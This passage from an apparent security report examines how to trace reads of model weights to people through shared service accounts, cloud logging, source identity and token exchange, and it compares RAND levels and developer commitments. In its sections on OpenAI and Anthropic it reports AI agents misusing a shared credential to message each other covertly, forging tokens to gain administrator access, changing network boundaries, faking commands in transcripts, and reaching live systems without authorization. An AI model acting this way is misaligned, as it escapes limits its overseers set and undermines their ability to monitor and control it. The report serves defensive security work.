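The developer also has to concentrate its effort on the identities that matter most. For the five that touch or can reach weights, it can write the policies from the design and use the log only to check for unused rights and for requests the design omitted. Taking the same care over all 1,200 of its service accounts and roles, at half an hour each, would take one engineer 15 weeks. For most of those, automatic removal of unused rights, with a week's warning and a way to restore them, is probably the best the developer will get.

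## Tracing actions through shared service accounts to a person

Someone who finds an unexplained read in an audit log will want to ask the person behind it what they were doing. Suppose the example developer used to run all its training under one role, `training-shared`, and forty researchers could submit jobs that used it. Here is a shortened log entry from that time:

```
time      2026-03-11 16:42:07 UTC
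action    GetObject
identity  assumed-role/training-shared/train
address   10.4.18.22
file      runs/57/step-090000/part-001
```

The last part of the identity, `train`, is a session name, which the program requesting the credentials normally chooses. The developer's training library used `train` for every job. Security Boulevard's *Solving the AWS Roles Mystery* (2021) prints a similar AWS log entry, which contains a role called `user_lister` and a session called `listing_users` but doesn't identify a person.

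An investigator can still shorten the list of forty. The address belongs to a machine, and the scheduler's records, if anyone kept them, show which jobs were on that machine at 16:42. That might leave three jobs by three researchers, and the investigator may be unable to tell which of them was responsible.

### Reads that never reach the log

The audit log may have no entry for a read of a stored file. AWS classes these reads as data events, which its audit log, CloudTrail, does not record by default, according to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*. Google Cloud also doesn't log storage reads by default. An administrator can turn on this logging in either cloud, but earlier reads will remain unlogged.

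Even with logging on, the reads don't appear in CloudTrail's Event history, the console page a responder may well open first. AWS's *Why don't Amazon S3 object-level API actions appear* explains that responders have to query the stored logs instead. A responder who doesn't know this could see no reads of the weights bucket on that page and conclude that nobody accessed it.

Cost is the main reason to leave this logging off. Tenable's *Ensure that Object-level logging for write events is enabled for S3 bucket* recommends object-level logging but warns that it may greatly increase the number of events and add charges. A program that fetches a 2-terabyte checkpoint in 8-megabyte pieces makes 250,000 requests, and each is an event. The developer can limit the expense by logging only the weights bucket. (Where the logging was off, the key service's log may fill part of the gap.)

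### How people come to act through a machine identity

| Route | What the storage log contains | Where the person's name may be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared key | The key's account and a network address | Nowhere, if several people have copies |
| Impersonation | The service account | The record of who requested its credentials |
| Submitted job | The job's account | The scheduler's record of the submission |
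| Build trigger | The build system's role | The code host's record of the commit or approval |
| Chat or agent tool | The tool's service account | The tool's own history, if it keeps one |

Outside the first row, a person's name is usually recorded somewhere, but it has to be connected to the read. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes how hard this became at a large company whose teams had each built their own servers to connect AI assistants to internal tools. Some servers had no authentication, and others used one key for all callers. To find out who had used which tool on a given day, someone had to correlate incompatible logs from a dozen systems.

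The recorded name can also be the wrong one. At TanStack, a maintainer started the poisoned release workflow by merging an unrelated fix, so a record of who triggered the build would have pointed to an innocent person.

### Mechanisms that carry the name along

In April 2021, AWS introduced source identity, a short text, such as a user name, that a program can attach when it requests credentials for a role. CloudTrail then includes the text in its log entries for most actions taken with those credentials. Before that, investigators had to piece together several entries, possibly from several accounts, as AWS (2021) acknowledged. The text stays the same if the session takes on another role. A role's trust policy can require a source identity, and can also require it to match the caller's own user name, which prevents the caller from entering a colleague's name.

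The Kubernetes token that a training job exchanges for cloud credentials contains the service account and the pod, but has no field for the researcher. The scheduler therefore has to request the job's AWS credentials and fill in the name of whoever submitted the job, which makes it a token broker with all the dangers described earlier. AWS warns that a request that sets a source identity fails if the role's trust policy doesn't permit it, so missing a single role during rollout can stop the jobs that depend on it. Wiz's *AWS Console Session Traceability* reports that many customers haven't set the feature up.

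Session tags are labels on the same credentials, for example `run=58`. The developer can make them persist when the session takes on another role. CloudTrail normally records the tags only in the entry for issuing the credentials, so an investigator has to match that entry to later ones by the temporary key's ID. If the role is in another account, the request for credentials appears in both accounts' logs, but the reads appear only in the logs of the role's own account. EKS Pod Identity's automatic tags identify only the pod, so an investigator still needs the scheduler's records to find the person.

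When a researcher impersonates a service account in Google Cloud, the log entry lists the account as the principal and the researcher in a field called `serviceAccountDelegationInfo`. If the researcher instead starts a job with the account attached, the job gets its credentials from the machine it runs on, so that field can't contain the researcher. The researcher then appears only in the record of who created the job.

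Kubernetes impersonation headers let one identity make a request on behalf of another. When a researcher submits a job through an internal website, the website can add a header with the researcher's name. The API server then checks the researcher's permissions and records both identities, instead of only the website's account. Podala Narasimha recommends the same for AI agents, with a narrow rule on which users each agent may impersonate, since an identity that can impersonate anyone is an administrator in practice. The headers apply only to a single request, so Kubernetes' job controller later creates the pods under its own name. To keep the pods traceable to the researcher, an admission step can copy the submitter's name onto the job and its pods as an annotation that researchers can't edit.

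Token exchange, standardized as RFC 8693, puts both parties in the token:

```json
{
  "sub": "m.okafor",
  "act": {"sub": "eval-agent"},
  "aud": "checkpoint-service"
}
```

Here `sub` is the user and `act`, short for actor, is the agent working for her. Kumar and colleagues adopted this when employees began asking agents to act for them, because an ordinary token has room for only one subject. Their gateway also handles the harder case of a tool that works only through a service account. It checks that the user may use that account before attaching the account's credential, and it records both the user and the account. However, a cloud bucket doesn't directly accept a token with `sub` and `act`. If a service receives the token and then reads the bucket under its own role, the user's name won't appear in the storage log unless the service passes it on as a source identity.

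All of these depend on the scheduler or gateway filling in the right name. A signed job manifest makes that name easier to check. Before submitting a job, the researcher signs a description of it, including the image's hash, the command, the starting checkpoint and the service account. The scheduler verifies the signature, starts only a job that matches, and stores the manifest where nobody can alter it. An attacker who takes over the scheduler can still invent a job, but can't forge the researcher's signature for it. The manifest doesn't cover code that the job downloads after it starts, or anything that someone types into a shell inside it.

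### When one job starts another

Most of these mechanisms fail when one job starts another. Suppose a researcher's training job finishes and calls the scheduler to start an evaluation. The request comes from the training job's service account, with no researcher involved, and the evaluation's reads carry that account's name or no name at all.

When one job starts another, the scheduler should identify the first job from its credential, look up who submitted it, and copy that person's name to the new job. This requires each job to have its own credential. The scheduler shouldn't rely on a name supplied by the first job, because malicious code in that job could supply somebody else's. If the first job instead leaves a message in a queue for a later program, its credential isn't passed along with the message, so the queue has to record which job wrote each message.

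Some jobs, such as a nightly evaluation, are started by a schedule rather than a person. Kumar and colleagues never let such automations obtain a user's identity, so the log should name only the service account. A separate register can list the person responsible for the schedule, who is the right one to ask about an unusual read but didn't necessarily cause it.

### The same read with attribution

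Suppose the example developer now gives each run its own role, and its scheduler sets the source identity. The researcher who copied run 57's checkpoint through the zero-step run 58 would now leave this entry:

```
time             2026-10-05 16:42:07 UTC
action           GetObject
identity         assumed-role/train-58/run-58
source identity  m.okafor
key ID           ASIA...7Q2K
file             runs/57/step-090000/part-001
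```

The key ID leads to the entry for issuing the credentials, which is tagged with the manifest's hash. The manifest contains the command, which sets the number of steps to zero. An investigator could find all this within minutes and would then have a specific question to ask.

The entry proves only that a credential issued for run 58 read the file. It implicates Okafor if the scheduler filled in the right name, nobody had stolen her login, and no package in her image read the file. If four such conditions are independent and each holds 98 percent of the time, all four hold about 92 percent of the time. In a real theft they are less likely to hold, because a careful thief will try to make one of them fail. The attackers who breached CircleCI used a login session stolen from an engineer's laptop, so even perfect attribution would have led to that engineer.

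### OpenAI's shared package-server credential

According to OpenAI, many workloads on its research cluster used the same credential for the package server by design, so that agents could install software. From May 2026, agents used the credential to leave each other messages on the server, without exploiting any flaw. On June 26, they used it to obtain a genuine refresh token, which they submitted with a forged administrator token. A flaw caused the server to return a valid administrator token. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on July 5 and removed the shared credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6.

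It is reasonable to infer that sharing the credential made it harder for OpenAI to work out which agents were responsible and slowed its investigation, since the server couldn't distinguish workloads by a credential they all held. OpenAI doesn't say this, but it lists "insufficient attribution" among the risks that its sandbox controls were meant to address. The effect was limited, since responders traced the June 27 network scan to an evaluation while the credential was still in use.

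Transcripts of what each agent had done later gave investigators better evidence than the server's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced messages to individual agents by matching them to these transcripts. Few companies have such a transcript for a human researcher. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale faked commands in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records.

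Removing the credential did not give each workload its own identity. OpenAI's list of the early July repairs doesn't include separate credentials, and the agents soon found a part of the server that required no login, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On July 9, the server also issued access tokens valid for a year to anonymous callers. For attribution, anonymous access is worse than a shared credential, which limits the suspects to those who hold it. When the example developer retires a shared credential, it should give every job its own and turn off anonymous access at the same time.

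### Clearing, accusing and cutting off a suspect

When forty people share an account, investigators can't use its log to clear any of them, so the innocent remain under suspicion until other evidence turns up. An innocent researcher therefore has as much reason as the employer to want actions traced to a person. Partial evidence can do a different kind of harm, because investigators may settle on whoever already seems likely. In the ByteDance case, the login records that former colleagues described left only a short list of suspects, but identifying the person responsible takes further evidence.

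Sharing a service account probably weakens deterrence too. An insider who expects investigators to get no further than a list of forty researchers has less to fear, since an employer is unlikely to dismiss all of them over one copied checkpoint. This argument rests on incentives, and an insider who plans to leave the country with the weights may not care about being identified. It seems most relevant to less serious misuse, such as looking at another team's unreleased model.

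The most immediate cost appears when the developer has to revoke access. If 200 jobs use `training-shared`, on 100 processors each, and last saved half an hour ago on average, cutting off the role could waste 10,000 processor-hours and stop everybody's work. A responder who isn't sure of an alert will hesitate to do that, and the thief can keep copying in the meantime. With a source identity in every session, the developer can block one person across the jobs that share the role:

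```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "m.okafor"}
  }
}
```

This stops requests from her jobs and leaves the other 39 researchers' jobs running. The trust policy has to require a source identity, because credentials issued without one aren't affected. OpenAI is building comparable tools for agents that can halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task.

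A shared key causes the same problem when someone leaves. They may have a copy, so the developer has to replace the key for everyone who stays. If that takes a week of coordination between teams, it is likely to happen late or not at all.

### Attribution as surveillance of staff

A log that ties every read to a person is also a detailed record of how people work. A manager could work out from checkpoint reads alone who starts late, whose runs keep failing, and who has been looking at a rival team's results. The log could also identify an employee who was gathering evidence of a safety problem before reporting it. Most of this information is already in the scheduler's records, but once those are joined to the storage log, a manager can get it with a single query.

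Researchers who resent attribution can defeat it. They might lend each other logins or run everything through one colleague's long-lived job, and the developer would again have a shared account, now with a misleading name on it. Keeping attribution narrow enough for staff to accept therefore has a security justification as well as an ethical one.

One way is to use a random code for each run as the source identity and keep the list of codes and names elsewhere. Opening the list would require a stated reason and a second person's approval, and would be logged. A code for each run works better than a permanent one for each person, because colleagues would soon learn who each permanent code belonged to. But blocking a suspect then requires looking up all their runs first, possibly at night with a transfer under way. The developer could let the person on call open the list in an emergency, with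 a review the next day.

The developer can also choose which actions to trace to a person. Recording a person's name or code for each read of weights is easy to justify, because these reads are relatively few and a single theft could expose a model that took months to train. Doing the same for every read of documentation or public training data is much harder to justify, and the service account's name is probably enough for those.

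## What AI developers and security standards commit to for machine access

AI developers publish a good deal about protecting their model weights, but little about what individual service accounts are allowed to do. A developer can sincerely commit to protecting its weights and still have a wildcard in the access policy for the bucket that stores its checkpoints.

### RAND's five security levels

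RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system can probably stop. It lists the measures RAND considers the minimum for each level. RAND says the list is not a complete standard, and it did not set up a process for certifying that a company has reached a level.

| Level | Attackers | Some rules for people | Some rules for software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
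| SL1 | Amateurs | Lowest privilege necessary, by role | Log which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Hardware security keys for sensitive work | Track what services and processes can access |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, insiders | No persistent access; caps on how many people have access | Interfaces that resist copying; no access for third-party services |
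| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Nobody can physically reach the weights alone | Limits on outbound data, enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | States that make the developer a top priority | Several people approve any data leaving the network | Weights stay on an isolated network or in hardware that cannot output them |

The rules are more exact for people than for software. SL1 applies least privilege to users, in a few roles such as engineering and human resources. SL2 is the first level to cover services and processes, and it requires the security team to track their access and frequently remove unnecessary permissions. SL3 also prohibits any device on the network from holding credentials it doesn't need for its function. Hugging Face's dataset worker, which had production secrets in its environment, would probably have violated the SL3 rule.

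SL3 also caps the number of people with each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them. RAND sets no such cap for service accounts. The closest rule requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve any copying of the full weights, and each approval covers a fixed number of copies. The example developer's serving fleet copies the weights whenever a replica starts, so the developer would have to approve a maximum in advance, say 10,000 replicas, and get new approval if traffic required more.

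At SL3, even authorized users can't read the weights directly and must work through "a software interface that reduces risk of the weights being illegitimately copied." One of RAND's options is a reviewed interface with a few narrow functions, such as accepting text and returning the model's answer. Even a small addition can defeat the interface. For example, if a function returns one weight by its position, a program can call it repeatedly until it has them all. RAND's other options are a server that runs any code but can send out very little data, and a computer on an isolated network. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, satisfy none of these options. The example developer's evaluation reader, which can read a whole checkpoint, doesn't satisfy any of them either.

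RAND's figures for the output-limited server are not quite consistent. It suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. It also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each of up to 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will copy only 4 bits of each weight. If the model uses 16 bits per weight, a usable copy takes 250 gigabytes. A researcher with one account would need almost 21 years to send that out, but an attacker who controlled all 50 would need five months. Any service account that sets the quotas therefore needs about as much protection as the weights.

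At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes in total may leave the isolated network each month. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers wasn't yet feasible, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, describes a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 she informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but that estimate is now well over a year old.

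Thiergart also argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider. For machine access, this means a job's permissions have to be safe even if the model running in it is looking for ways to misuse them. She lists as an open question whether a model can answer users at all under SL5.

### OpenAI's commitments before and after July 2026

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) says the company defines its infrastructure in code and its CI system enforces that configuration, usually several times a day. If an engineer widens a role by hand, a system like this can reverse the change within hours, but it will also enforce any mistake in the code. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with compensating controls, because the needs of research change quickly.

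After the July 2026 intrusions and tests of an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI announced stricter controls for its most capable models in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7. The controls included restricted network and tool access, sandboxes, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet comply. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

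A pause is a stronger commitment than a promise to fix something later, because it costs the company money and everyone whose job is waiting wants the repair finished. Outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account of which workloads met the conditions.

OpenAI's August 26 technical report contains the fullest plan. High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in virtual machines, behind separate network controls on the sandbox and the cluster. These workloads must not reach the internet directly or through another service, except through a cache that some workflows need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services these workloads use, and will monitor identity and access activity across its research environments.

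OpenAI removed the package server's shared credential from new workloads in July, and its August 18 post mentions changes to "reduce standing privileges," which are rights an identity holds all the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises "further controlling access to model weights" but doesn't explain how. It gives no maximum lifetime for credentials and no limit on the number of service accounts that can read weights. OpenAI may have such rules but withhold them to avoid helping attackers.

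Nearly all these rules apply to workloads. The clearest new duty for employees is to answer alerts. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The outside reviews by CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research mostly examined what had already happened, though CrowdStrike also helped identify improvements. For Astra, OpenAI said government agencies and safety organizations would test the model's capabilities, but those tests wouldn't show who can read its weights. The remediation went through OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI's plan doesn't mention an outside test of the finished controls.

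### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines the company's security goal as preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. RAND's levels address only theft, so Anthropic's goal gives more reason to restrict programs' write access to checkpoints as well as their read access.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced separate measures for people and machines when it activated its ASL-3 protections (a level on its own scale, not RAND's). Access to weights would require authorization from two people. Anthropic also limited outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary and planned to tighten them.

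Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) responds to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned changes to containment and monitoring, introduced rules for outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) summarizes the changes as real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter training controls. OpenAI's emphasis is much the same. According to ITPro, Anthropic was still only planning an independent review with METR at the time.

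The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Staff can use these levels to judge how ambitious their security should be, but the levels are as vague about service accounts as RAND's scale is. An outsider would need access to Google's systems to check whether the company had met them.

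### Isolation or narrower credentials

Some outside commentators on the July intrusions, including SANS Internet Storm Center and Tailscale, call for narrower or shorter-lived credentials. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead emphasizes gaps in monitoring and governance.

The argument for isolation rests on the assumption that attackers will obtain some credentials. If models can find new software flaws faster than engineers can fix them, an attacker will eventually control a program with useful rights. A limit at the network edge applies whichever identity the attacker has taken over. This matters most for the serving fleet, which has to read the released weights under any access policy. A cap on outbound data can make stealing those weights very slow.

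The time needed to steal a model depends on the cap on outbound traffic. If the whole fleet can send out only 10 megabits a second, a thief needs 18.5 days to copy a released model of 2 terabytes, or 4.6 days after reducing its 16-bit weights to 4 bits. That gives the developer time to notice the theft if someone is monitoring the traffic.

RAND's SL4 is far stricter, with a suggested hardware limit on outgoing data of about 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, across all connections. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 3.2 kilobytes a second. At four bytes per token (a word or part of one), that allows 800 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 20 simultaneous users. RAND allows several protected installations, and if each gets its own 5 percent, the developer can serve more people. But an attacker who controls a thousand installations could then steal 50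 copies of the model a year. RAND says setting the right threshold needs more research.

Every cap also needs an exception, because the developer will sometimes have to move a checkpoint to another data center and can't wait 18.5 days for the transfer. The exception is a fast link, and any service account that can use that link to send data to an arbitrary destination can avoid the cap.

The case for narrower credentials is that once isolation had failed at OpenAI's package server, what the agents could do next depended largely on the rights of the programs they took over. A bandwidth cap would hardly have slowed that part of the attack, because a stolen token contains very little data. A cap also doesn't prevent an attacker from overwriting or deleting a checkpoint where it is stored.

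Isolation also depends on permissions, because an identity that can edit network settings can change the network's boundaries. Agents at OpenAI did this when they created load balancers. OpenAI's plan includes controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own boundaries. Before relying on a cap, the example developer should make sure that none of its five identities can edit network settings. It should then prioritize the cap for the serving fleet, and narrower rights for the CI builder and the checkpoint writer, which can cause great damage without sending out much data.

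### General guidance and the law

General security guidance covers service accounts more directly than AI developers do. In 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list of the top ten risks for non-human identities. The list includes excessive privileges, long-lived secrets and the reuse of one identity in several places. Hugging Face's connector credential combined two of these risks, since it had administrator rights and worked in every cluster. The list also includes people using a machine's identity for their own work, as a researcher does by opening a shell in a training job. It describes risks and doesn't set requirements that a company could pass or fail.

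NIST's SP 800-207A (2023) recommends basing access policies on the identities of services as well as users, rather than on network location. Its SP 800-204D (2024) covers the security of build pipelines, including signed evidence of how a build ran. RAND's SL2 calls for NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, and its SL4 calls for SLSA Level 3 on all software. RAND warns that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies or prevent tampering with source code, so the developer would have to verify every package separately. It also doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many packages.

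California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. That wording is broad enough to cover a training job's service account, but the law sets no technical minimum, such as a limit on credential lifetime, and doesn't require an outside audit of permissions. A developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it some reason to keep the text vague.

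### Whether a cloud provider counts as an insider

Most developers rent at least some of their machines, so another company's staff and software also run the systems that hold the weights. A security standard may not cover attacks by insiders, so it matters whether that company's staff and software count as insiders.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 protections had to stop. It defined them by their access to systems that process model weights, including temporary access they could request. Critics pointed out that, read literally, this definition could cover many executives and technicians at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the policy would not promise protection against them. Anthropic's side of the dispute preferred a narrower reading that counts only people with authorized access to the weights.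 Under that reading, the company has to stop attacks by data-center staff who lack that authorization. Critics doubted that it could, given what a skilled team can do with unlimited physical access to a server.

Cloud providers can limit ordinary staff access reasonably well. AWS says its employees have no way to log in to a customer's machine on Nitro, the system that runs its virtual machines, and the security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gap that would undermine this. Physical attacks are harder to rule out, and RAND noted in 2024 that the protected environments then available on graphics processors didn't defend against them.

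RAND's requirements for the cloud provider get stricter at each security level. A standard cloud data center satisfies the physical requirements of SL2. SL3 requires a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, as well as machines that the developer shares with no other organization. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the hardware, and RAND suspects that standard cloud service can't meet that level's requirements.

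The example developer would have difficulty meeting SL3's rule that "no third-party service has access to the weights" because its storage service decrypts each checkpoint before delivering it. Encrypting the files before upload would prevent the storage service from reading them, but the rented processors would still need the decrypted weights.

The provider's software also acts under its own machine identities, such as the Google Cloud service agents that Unit 42 exploited. The developer should include these accounts when it maps which identities can reach a checkpoint, however it classifies the provider's employees.
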